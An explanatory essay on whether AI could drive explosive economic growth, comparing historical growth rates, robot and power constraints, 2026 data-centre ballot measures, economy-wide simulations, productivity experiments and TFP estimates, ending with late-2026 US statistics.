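| What grew | Growth per year | Time to double |
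|---|---|---|
| US tank production, Second World War | 347% | 6 months |
| World AI computing capacity since 2022 | 228% | 7 months |
| US fighter plane production, Second World War | 180% | 8 months |
| Soviet tank production, Second World War | 91% | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 70% | 16 months |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars during their booms | about 41% | 2 years |
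| *Explosive growth* | *30%* | *2.6 years* |
| China's whole economy, peak | 15% | 5 years |
| China's whole economy, sustained | 10% | 7.3 years |

Every case above the 30 percent line is a single product or a narrow group of them. Car factories switched to making tanks, and data centres draw on chip plants and builders that used to serve other customers. An economy can't expand every industry at once by taking resources from other industries. Even with wartime money, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

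China is the better comparison for a whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth needs only twice China's peak rate, and that AI could help with construction. China's growth was easier because it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. But China also had to find people to staff every new factory, so an economy that can build its workers could grow faster than China did.

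### Robots, chips and power in late 2026

Factories now use 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number grew 9 percent in 2025, a pace that would double it in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach only 806,000 in 2029. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed task, so their growth shows how slowly older automation spreads.

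The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from almost nothing. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports shipment counts for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Few of these robots replace workers yet. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that companies and institutions bought roughly 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, but that many went to research or to collecting training data, and that carmakers were testing at most a few dozen per plant.

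In the most informative factory test so far, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Older robots needed a lot of special programming to sort loose parts like these. But with one failure in 25, someone still has to stand by, and the result covers only one task in a pilot.

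If robots became good enough for most manual work, factories would still need time to make them. Denain and Rivière find that a new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry used any. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Ten million robots working three shifts would do the work of 30 million people, a small share of the billions who do physical work. The estimate leaves out robots that build robots, so it covers only the slow early stage of growth.

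AI chips are multiplying far faster than robots, as the table shows, but they need power. US data centres with a capacity of 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small projects of 20 to 30 megawatts because of delays at their largest sites. Power could also hold back a wider boom. In Binder's simulation of the first years after full automation, electricity generation takes about four years to double (19 percent growth a year) and another two years to double again.

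### Rules, materials and slow experiments

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation would block explosive growth at between 10 and 33 percent. Governments can find and inspect the large data centres AI depends on, and a law that required human judges or doctors would create a weak link. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to work much like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped more countries from getting the bomb, because they think the gains would be too large to give up and countries would fear falling behind militarily. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to ban the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans.

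The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology away from other people. But building permits still give people the power to keep it out of their own town.

The economist Matt Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", which he and Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Crops take a season to grow, diseases take time to progress, drugs need trials, and buildings need planning permission and environmental assessments. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but together they probably would. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once, for example by launching a hundred rocket designs together instead of one a year, and replace some tests with simulations. This is speculative, as Clancy says. However, Binder's yearly doubling needs no new science, so slow experiments are a bigger obstacle to later acceleration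 than to the first few doublings.

Besiroglu proposes that a shortage of a resource can stop growth only if the economy can't do without it, even much better technology can't provide a substitute, and a huge effort can't raise its supply about tenfold. Binder thinks only oil would run short, after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even much costlier minerals would slow growth only a little, as long as the economy could move enough machines into mining in time.

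### The votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures rejected data-centre development, and that an organiser in Florida found that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

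Many of the measures are narrow. Some apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, others last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed just three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Local opposition of all kinds blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025).

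Binder argues that if one state keeps the machines out, construction will move to a neighbouring state, but this works only while neighbouring states are willing to accept it. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that all 18 Ohio communities with a measure on the ballot voted for limits on data centres, and that campaigners want a 2027 statewide vote on a constitutional ban on those above 25 megawatts. An industrial explosion would also need mines, power lines and robot factories, so many more towns would have projects to vote on.

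National governments can restrict the machines too. In late July the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on security grounds, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين تهيمن على سوق الروبوتات البشرية عالمياً بحصة تتجاوز 97 بالمائة* (2026). Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year.

### Ceilings, late starts and slower growth

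Land and sunlight limit how large the economy can get, but by the earlier estimates they leave room for at least 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year. Tasks that only people can do would limit growth sooner. Binder estimates that if these make up one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, which would take a little over 11 years at 30 percent. A worldwide ban on robot factories would also limit growth, for as long as every country complied.

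A shortage of reducers or a 180-day moratorium mostly delays the start of growth. But enough separate delays can spread the growth over so many years that it never becomes explosive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, if output takes 80 years to rise 10,000-fold, it grows only 12 percent a year. But they think full automation would take 30 to 40 years at most once AI has begun to speed up growth, which would bring the rate to around 30 percent.

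Delays that recur with every new factory lower the growth rate itself. Suppose the stock of equipment would double every year if new equipment started work as soon as someone paid for it. If it starts L years later, the continuous growth rate g satisfies g·e^(gL) = 0.69.

| Wait before new equipment starts work | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 100% |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 56% |
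| 2 years | 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 16% |

Growth drops below 30 percent a year once the wait for a new factory exceeds about 3.7 years. If the factory takes two years to build, as is common in the West, that leaves about 20 months for permits and a power connection.

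## Simulations of the whole economy

The price of machines affects how much a two-year wait for a factory slows growth, and that price depends partly on how much the economy spends on making and improving machines. Economists can work through such interactions with a simulation. They write down equations like those in the earlier sections, choose numbers that match today's economy (called calibration), and have a computer calculate each year from the one before. Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast cases came from such a simulation.

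A simulation of the whole economy projects output, investment and jobs over time. It shows what a set of assumptions implies when they all hold together, so if the result is absurd, at least one of them must be wrong. A simulation can't predict whether AI will do half of all office work by 2030. Researchers have to assume that, and the simulation then calculates how much richer it would make people.

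### From chips to output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, computer chips, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the division that makes people best off over time, giving future consumption somewhat less weight than present consumption. The model links investment to output in five steps.

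1. Investment buys computing hardware. The simulation starts in 2025 with spending of about $200 billion a year, and 30 percent of the hardware wears out annually. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, because chip factories take about two years to build.
2. Software multiplies what the hardware can do. "Effective compute" is computing capacity times the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that needs half as many operations doubles the effective compute of every existing chip, while a better chip design only helps with new purchases.
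3. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Full automation takes a training run about 60 billion times as large as the largest at the start of 2025, though letting a model compute for longer on each task can make up for a factor of about 300. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at first. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 15 percentage points.
4. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers". At 2025 prices, one digital worker needs about $1 million of hardware for the hardest tasks and less than a cent's worth for the easiest. Both costs fall as chips and software improve.
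5. People and digital workers together produce output, using ordinary capital. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't do hold output back. People who lose their tasks to AI move to the remaining ones immediately.

Higher output then pays for more chips, and the loop starts again. *GATE* keeps TFP constant, so it has no other source of technological progress. Growth speeds up because the economy can accumulate digital workers, as in the theory of machines that replace labour.

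### Fast growth and a $25 trillion problem

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that on its default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected explosive growth near full automation, but not such large effects so long before it.

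A rough calculation shows that those rates require AI to take over tasks very quickly. With an elasticity of 0.6, going from 10 percent of tasks automated to 30 percent raises output by at most about 90 percent, even if machines do those tasks in unlimited amounts and ordinary capital keeps pace. At 20 percent growth a year, output would rise that much in three and a half years. In the simulation, AI takes over tasks quickly enough because the planner spends enormous sums on it.

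The model's best plan for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24 percent of world output. That is more than a hundred times the $200 billion a year the model starts from. Growth then reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

They suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work even slightly sooner would be worth a lot. But they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. A model that is off by a factor of 100 on the first year's investment can't predict when anything will happen. Its growth rates at each level of automation are doubtful too, because they depend on how fast automation proceeds.

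The team tried three changes to make the model's assumptions more conservative. The planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never get past 30 percent of tasks, and people who lose their tasks never find others. With all three changes, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two changes reduce initial investment only to about 15 percent of world output, so the slower version has the same problem.

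Some of the model's other weaknesses understate growth, and others overstate it. Constant TFP makes growth too slow if AI speeds up science, and the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion. But it also leaves out shortages of training data and the delay while firms learn to use AI, which makes growth too fast. It treats tasks as differing only in complexity, so a large enough training run lets AI do a plumber's job without a robot. The estimate of the computing needed for full automation comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution, and its plausible range spans a factor of 100 million.

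### Three scenarios for 2030

Another way to avoid absurd investment plans is not to model the development of AI at all. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, let the user decide how good AI gets and how much people use it, then work out the effects on the US economy until 2030. The user sets five things about AI:

- the share of people's tasks that it affects
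- how often people actually use it for those tasks
- the productivity gain each time
- how often it does the work alone instead of helping a worker
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one it automates

In the model, only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) are exposed to AI. They employ 62 percent of US workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for those tasks a tenth of the time, or for 1.4 percent of all their work.

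| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
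| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The third row is the product of the first two. In the substantial scenario, AI has a part in 12 percent of people's work and cuts the cost of that work by about a third, which raises TFP by 3 percent. GDP rises by more than 8 percent because automated work needs machines, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would be without AI.

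In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger and GDP is 32 percent above the path without AI. The GDP gain depends a lot on how much capital investors supply. If capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain would be 21 percent. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, it would be 43 percent.

The 15 percent growth rate applies to the last year before 2030. Over the three and a half years from mid-2026, the economy grows 40 percent, an average of about 10 percent a year. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so AI's small effects on national statistics so far are compatible with any of them.

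Workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario, because their 45 percent share of an economy that is 32 percent larger equals about 60 percent of the original economy. Workers in non-cognitive occupations gain because their labour becomes scarce, while nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately, unemployment among cognitive workers would stay below 3 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

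### Little help from research and none from robots

Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. In the model, research gets a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so when AI makes GDP a third larger, research input also rises by a third. With returns to research of 0.35, that would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger, but most of the gain takes decades to arrive.

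The effect is much smaller than in the earlier example, where research input rose tenfold, because AI raises it by only a third here, not because ideas are harder to find. Korinek and colleagues argue that physical tasks still hold research back.

New ideas also don't lead to better AI in the model, so the user has to include any AI self-improvement in the productivity gain. The model therefore can't produce a growth explosion, and its creators call the research effect a likely lower bound. More than one outside reviewer also thought AI might speed up technology by more than this, according to Anthropic's public guide to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*

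The scenarios stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. Robots may not have time to take over much physical work by then, but the omission could matter enormously in the 2030s. Even without robots, growth could be very fast for a while. Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker moved to another occupation and capital kept pace. With the same elasticity and starting shares, output would rise about sevenfold, which is equivalent to 30 percent growth for seven years or 10 percent for twenty.

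Korinek and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells AI and benefits if customers and investors expect it to transform the economy. Their estimate of how many tasks AI affects comes from people's use of Claude, Anthropic's own model. More sceptical economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Ben Moll, commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The equations are public, so anyone can replace the assumptions. The conflict of interest matters more for which scenarios readers take seriously, and Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each one is.

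### AI as a tool and AI as a worker

The share of work that AI does alone is one of five inputs in those scenarios. It is the main question in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND that compares two extremes between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can also do research and ordinary work by themselves, and their number grows with the amount of computing hardware.

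Many of the model's inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Growth averages 1.8 percent a year without AI and 2.0 percent in Tool World. In Agent World the mean is 5.8 percent and the median is 4.6 percent. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is 3.55 times Tool World's on average, but a few runs with very large economies pull that figure up. After twenty years, an economy growing at 4.6 percent would be only about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2.0 percent.

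Much of the gap follows from how the model defines the two worlds. The number of people limits growth in Tool World, and Sytsma calls it unsurprising that removing this limit speeds up growth. Tool World also leaves out the direct help AI gives to nurses, engineers or shop managers. If that help raised their productivity by even 1 percent a year, growth would be far closer to Agent World's median.

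It is more surprising that Agent World doesn't grow faster. Its AI agents can replace people at any task, so there are no weak links, and each agent is at least as productive as a person. But many runs have too few agents. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which ranges over a factor of 1,000, and on the share of GDP that goes into computing hardware. That share ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent, well below the 24 percent that *GATE*'s planner invests in AI. Growth therefore depends on the cost of a machine worker, as it did in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation.

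Averages over twenty years can also hide a late acceleration. In runs where AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth in 2045 is higher than in Tool World by more than 15 percentage points a year according to the report's introduction, and by 25 or more according to its summary. Partial automation of research adds much less to growth.

*GATE* and Sytsma's model resemble an earlier paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume machines can do more complex ones as computing power grows. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, some of it always remains for people, and growth can stay close to its usual pace. If there is a limit, machines reach it after 20 years in one scenario and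 after 5 in another. Growth then speeds up sharply, although a fixed supply of raw materials can slow it again. Nobody knows whether human work has such a limit, so we can't tell from the model which path is more likely.

### What separates 2, 15 and 30 percent

None of these simulations needs a scientific revolution to reach double-digit growth. *GATE* passes 30 percent with no technological progress outside AI, and the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with research only slightly faster than usual. The results differ mostly because of how much work AI takes over, how soon, and how much investment follows. The table compares the modest and extreme scenarios with the default settings of *GATE*. The comparison is rough because the scenarios cover the United States and *GATE* covers the world.

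| Assumption | About 2% a year | About 15% a year | 30% a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, extreme | *GATE*, default settings |
| Work that AI takes on | 4% of all work, half of it alongside people | 30% of all work, nearly all of it alone | AI can do 50–70% of tasks |
| Speed | Up from 1.4% of work in three and a half years | Up from 1.4% of work in three and a half years | So fast that growth is already 23% in 2027 |
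| Physical work | Only people do it | Only people do it | AI can do it, given enough computing |
| Investment | Capital stock 2% larger than without AI | Capital stock 56% larger than without AI | About a quarter of world output goes into AI from the first year |
| Displaced workers | Few, and most find new jobs | Many stay unemployed | All move to other tasks at once |
| Progress outside AI | Almost unchanged | Slightly faster | None |

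## Productivity experiments and what they imply for the economy

Any simulation of AI's effect on the economy needs a figure for how much more people get done when they use it. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of 35 to 57 percent on each task, based on trials and on AI's effects on workers at leading firms. Trials are the most direct evidence, but most cover a single kind of work, and many used tools that companies have since replaced.

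### Customer support and the first coding assistants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company phased in an assistant based on a GPT language model. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour than those still waiting for it. Novices gained 34 percent and the most skilled agents much less, partly because the assistant passed the best agents' methods on to beginners.

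A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, measured the quality of the help as well as its speed, and found two problems that counting chats per hour would have missed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave randomly chosen agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Those who used it finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

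The size of the gain also depends on who uses the AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without AI. Everyone did better with AI, and the less educated gained most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people study a technical subject and found that skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted the gains, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse.

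In software, early trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as the developer types, showed larger gains. In one, developers finished 56 percent faster, measured as time saved, but they were only building a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company are better evidence because they covered 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. Developers with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that these results all come from autocomplete or chat tools, not from agents that carry out a whole task.

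### A slowdown, and a follow-up that developers avoided

METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. They then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent.

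The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. Because the study included so few developers, the true slowdown could be from 2 to 39 percent.

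METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Neither result rules out zero effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) calculates a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

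METR considers its figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also put people off. Their reluctance suggests the tools had become much more useful, but the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

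### More code, but not much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked more than 100,000 developers across three generations of AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180 percent.

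The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. People still had to review the code and prepare the releases, so those steps limited the gains.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have been about to get busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at non-AI tools and at each developer's activity before adoption. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

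These results make averages across studies hard to interpret. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 23 studies of programming and finds a moderate average gain of a third of a standard deviation, with large differences between settings. But it counts time saved, commits and lines of code as productivity, and those measures can give very different results for the same developer.

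### Why conversations suggest much larger savings

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic estimated time savings across many occupations in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with AI. Claude's estimates imply that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80 percent.

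The gap between an 80 percent time saving and the trial results is larger than the percentages make it look. Someone who needs 80 percent less time works five times as fast, while a support agent who resolves 15 percent more issues works 1.15 times as fast. Economists compare such factors by their natural logarithms, which add up over successive speedups.

| Work measured | Result with AI | Gain in logarithms |
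|---|---|---|
| Customer support, issues per hour | 15% more | 0.14 |
| Developers at three companies, tasks completed | 26% more | 0.23 |
| METR's first trial, time per task | 19% more | −0.17 |
| METR's follow-up, returning developers | 18% less time | 0.20 |
| METR's follow-up, new developers | 4% less time | 0.04 |
| Three generations of coding tools, commits | 180% more | 1.03 |
| Three generations of coding tools, releases | 30% more | 0.26 |
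| Claude conversations, time per task | 80% less | 1.61 |

Korinek and colleagues use a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 for mid-2026, about a quarter of the figure from conversations. Three things probably explain most of the gap.

The first is the time users spend checking answers after they close the chat, which the transcripts don't show. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, but the user then spends 42 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the saving falls from 80 percent to 33 percent. The gain in logarithms falls to 0.4, roughly what the trials suggest. Tamkin and McCrory compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly less accurate than developers' own estimates. But this tested how well Claude judges the length of a task, not how much time AI saves.

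Mistakes can also create work much later, often for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their productivity gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, Anthropic later adjusted for how reliably AI completes tasks, which lowered its estimate of AI's effect on US labour productivity growth from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

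Finally, people choose which tasks to give to AI. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, and each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The old list of work now takes six hours, a gain of 33 percent. But the engineer responds by writing eight code changes a day. That new list would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain looks like 50 percent. The true gain in value is somewhere in between.

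The distortion grows with the speedup. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same method gives 67 percent on the old tasks and 200 percent on the new ones. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value is 124 percent. Some of the new work may be worth very little, because people do it only now that it takes less time.

This affects Tamkin and McCrory's estimate because they applied the savings from conversations to whole categories of work, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos". People may bring Claude the memos it can write quickly and do the others themselves. METR's follow-up has the opposite bias, since developers withheld the tasks that AI would have helped with most. The average gain across ordinary work is probably somewhere between the two, but neither kind of study can show exactly where.

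### From one task to the whole economy

Cheaper work on a task matters to the economy in proportion to what that task costs. If a task makes up 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1 percent fewer resources. Adding this up over every task gives

gain in TFP = share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × share of that work done with AI × cost saving

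The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics that is accurate for small changes. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year and got about 0.7 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

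| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Share of those tasks worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |
| **TFP gain per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | |

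Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of costs that AI can reduce, which is 10.7 percent for Acemoglu and 34.2 percent for Aghion and Bunel. Every input is higher in the second column, and the differences multiply. The range of tasks matters most. With 60 percent for that input and the others unchanged, Acemoglu's result would have been about 0.2 points a year.

Experiments mainly help estimate the cost saving, where the two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.5. Acemoglu's 27 percent is halfway between the savings in early trials of customer support (14 percent) and professional writing (40 percent). A trial of one tool in one job can't settle the larger disagreements about how many tasks AI can do and how often it will be worth using.

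Tamkin and McCrory used the same approach. METR reconstructs their calculation as 11 percent of work, weighted by wages, times a gain of 1.61, or about 17 percent more output per worker. Tamkin and McCrory assume that everyone uses AI for those tasks within ten years, and report a gain of 1.8 percent a year in labour productivity. The corresponding TFP gain is lower, about 1.1 percent a year, because it leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity attracts.

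### The same sum with 2026 inputs

The mid-2026 starting point of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios can go into the formula: 14 percent of tasks affected, AI used for a tenth of that work, and a labour share of 60 percent. With their middle estimate for the gain per task, 0.35 in logarithms (a cost saving of about 30 percent), the sum is

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003

So AI would have raised TFP by about 0.3 percent so far. That is almost half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years, and the gain would reach his full estimate if people used AI for 23 percent of the affected work instead of 10 percent.

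The other rows in this table illustrate how much the answer can vary and are not forecasts. Each keeps labour's share at 60 percent and spreads the gain over ten years.

| Illustration | Tasks affected | Share done with AI | Gain per task (logarithm) | Total TFP gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.3% | – |
| Everyone uses AI for today's affected tasks | 14% | 100% | 0.35 | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
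| AI does half of all cognitive work, with larger gains | 62% | 50% | 0.80 | 15% | 1.5 points |
| AI does all cognitive work, with savings as large as in the conversations | 62% | 100% | 1.61 | 60% | 6 points |

The inputs are rough. The 10 percent, for example, is a judgement based on business surveys, in which 18 percent of US firms reported using AI in late 2025, mostly for a few tasks. The formula is also less accurate for larger changes, because it ignores how spending shifts towards tasks that stay slow. A more exact version from Korinek and colleagues, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, lowers the 60 percent in the last row to about 46 percent.

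The ten-year period is also an assumption, because the formula doesn't determine how long the change takes. If AI took over all cognitive work in two years, the last row would imply TFP growth of more than 20 percent a year, even with the more exact version. After those two years, growth would return to its old rate.

### What the formula holds fixed

The formula values savings on a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out goods and services that don't exist yet and most of what firms gain by reorganising. Tamkin and McCrory point out that the transformative gains from electricity and computing came from new ways of organising production, not from doing the old tasks faster. Firms are still working out how to do this with AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, firms that learned how others had reorganised their work around AI went on to find 44 percent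 more uses for it than firms that didn't.

The pace of invention is also fixed. If AI helps chemists find better battery materials, the formula includes the chemists' saved hours but not the better batteries. It also leaves out the loops that the case for explosive growth depends on, in which AI researchers improve AI and extra output pays for more machine workers. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, or even a much larger result from the same formula, is therefore not evidence for or against explosive growth.

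Most of the experiments are limited because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. Once an agent can do a whole job alone, the cost saving depends on how the agent's price compares with a worker's wage. Epoch AI's 2025 price estimates for hour-long software tasks imply a saving of at least 80 percent if nobody has to check the result. Measuring how often checking is unnecessary would require experiments that give agents whole projects and follow the results until customers use them.

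## What national statistics show so far

National statistics count what the whole economy produces, so they include the reorganised firms and new products that experiments on single tasks leave out. But they can't show what caused a change. At the end of 2026, the US figures show enormous spending on AI and economic growth at about its usual pace.

| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
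| GDP growth, July to September 2026, at an annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the previous quarter |
| GDP growth over the past four quarters | 2.3% | about 2% a year per person in the long run |
| Output per hour, over the past four quarters | 2.1% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | about $800 billion, or 2.5% of US GDP | about half as much in 2025 |
| Firms that use AI | about 20% | about 18% at the end of 2025 |
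| Unemployment, November 2026 | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |

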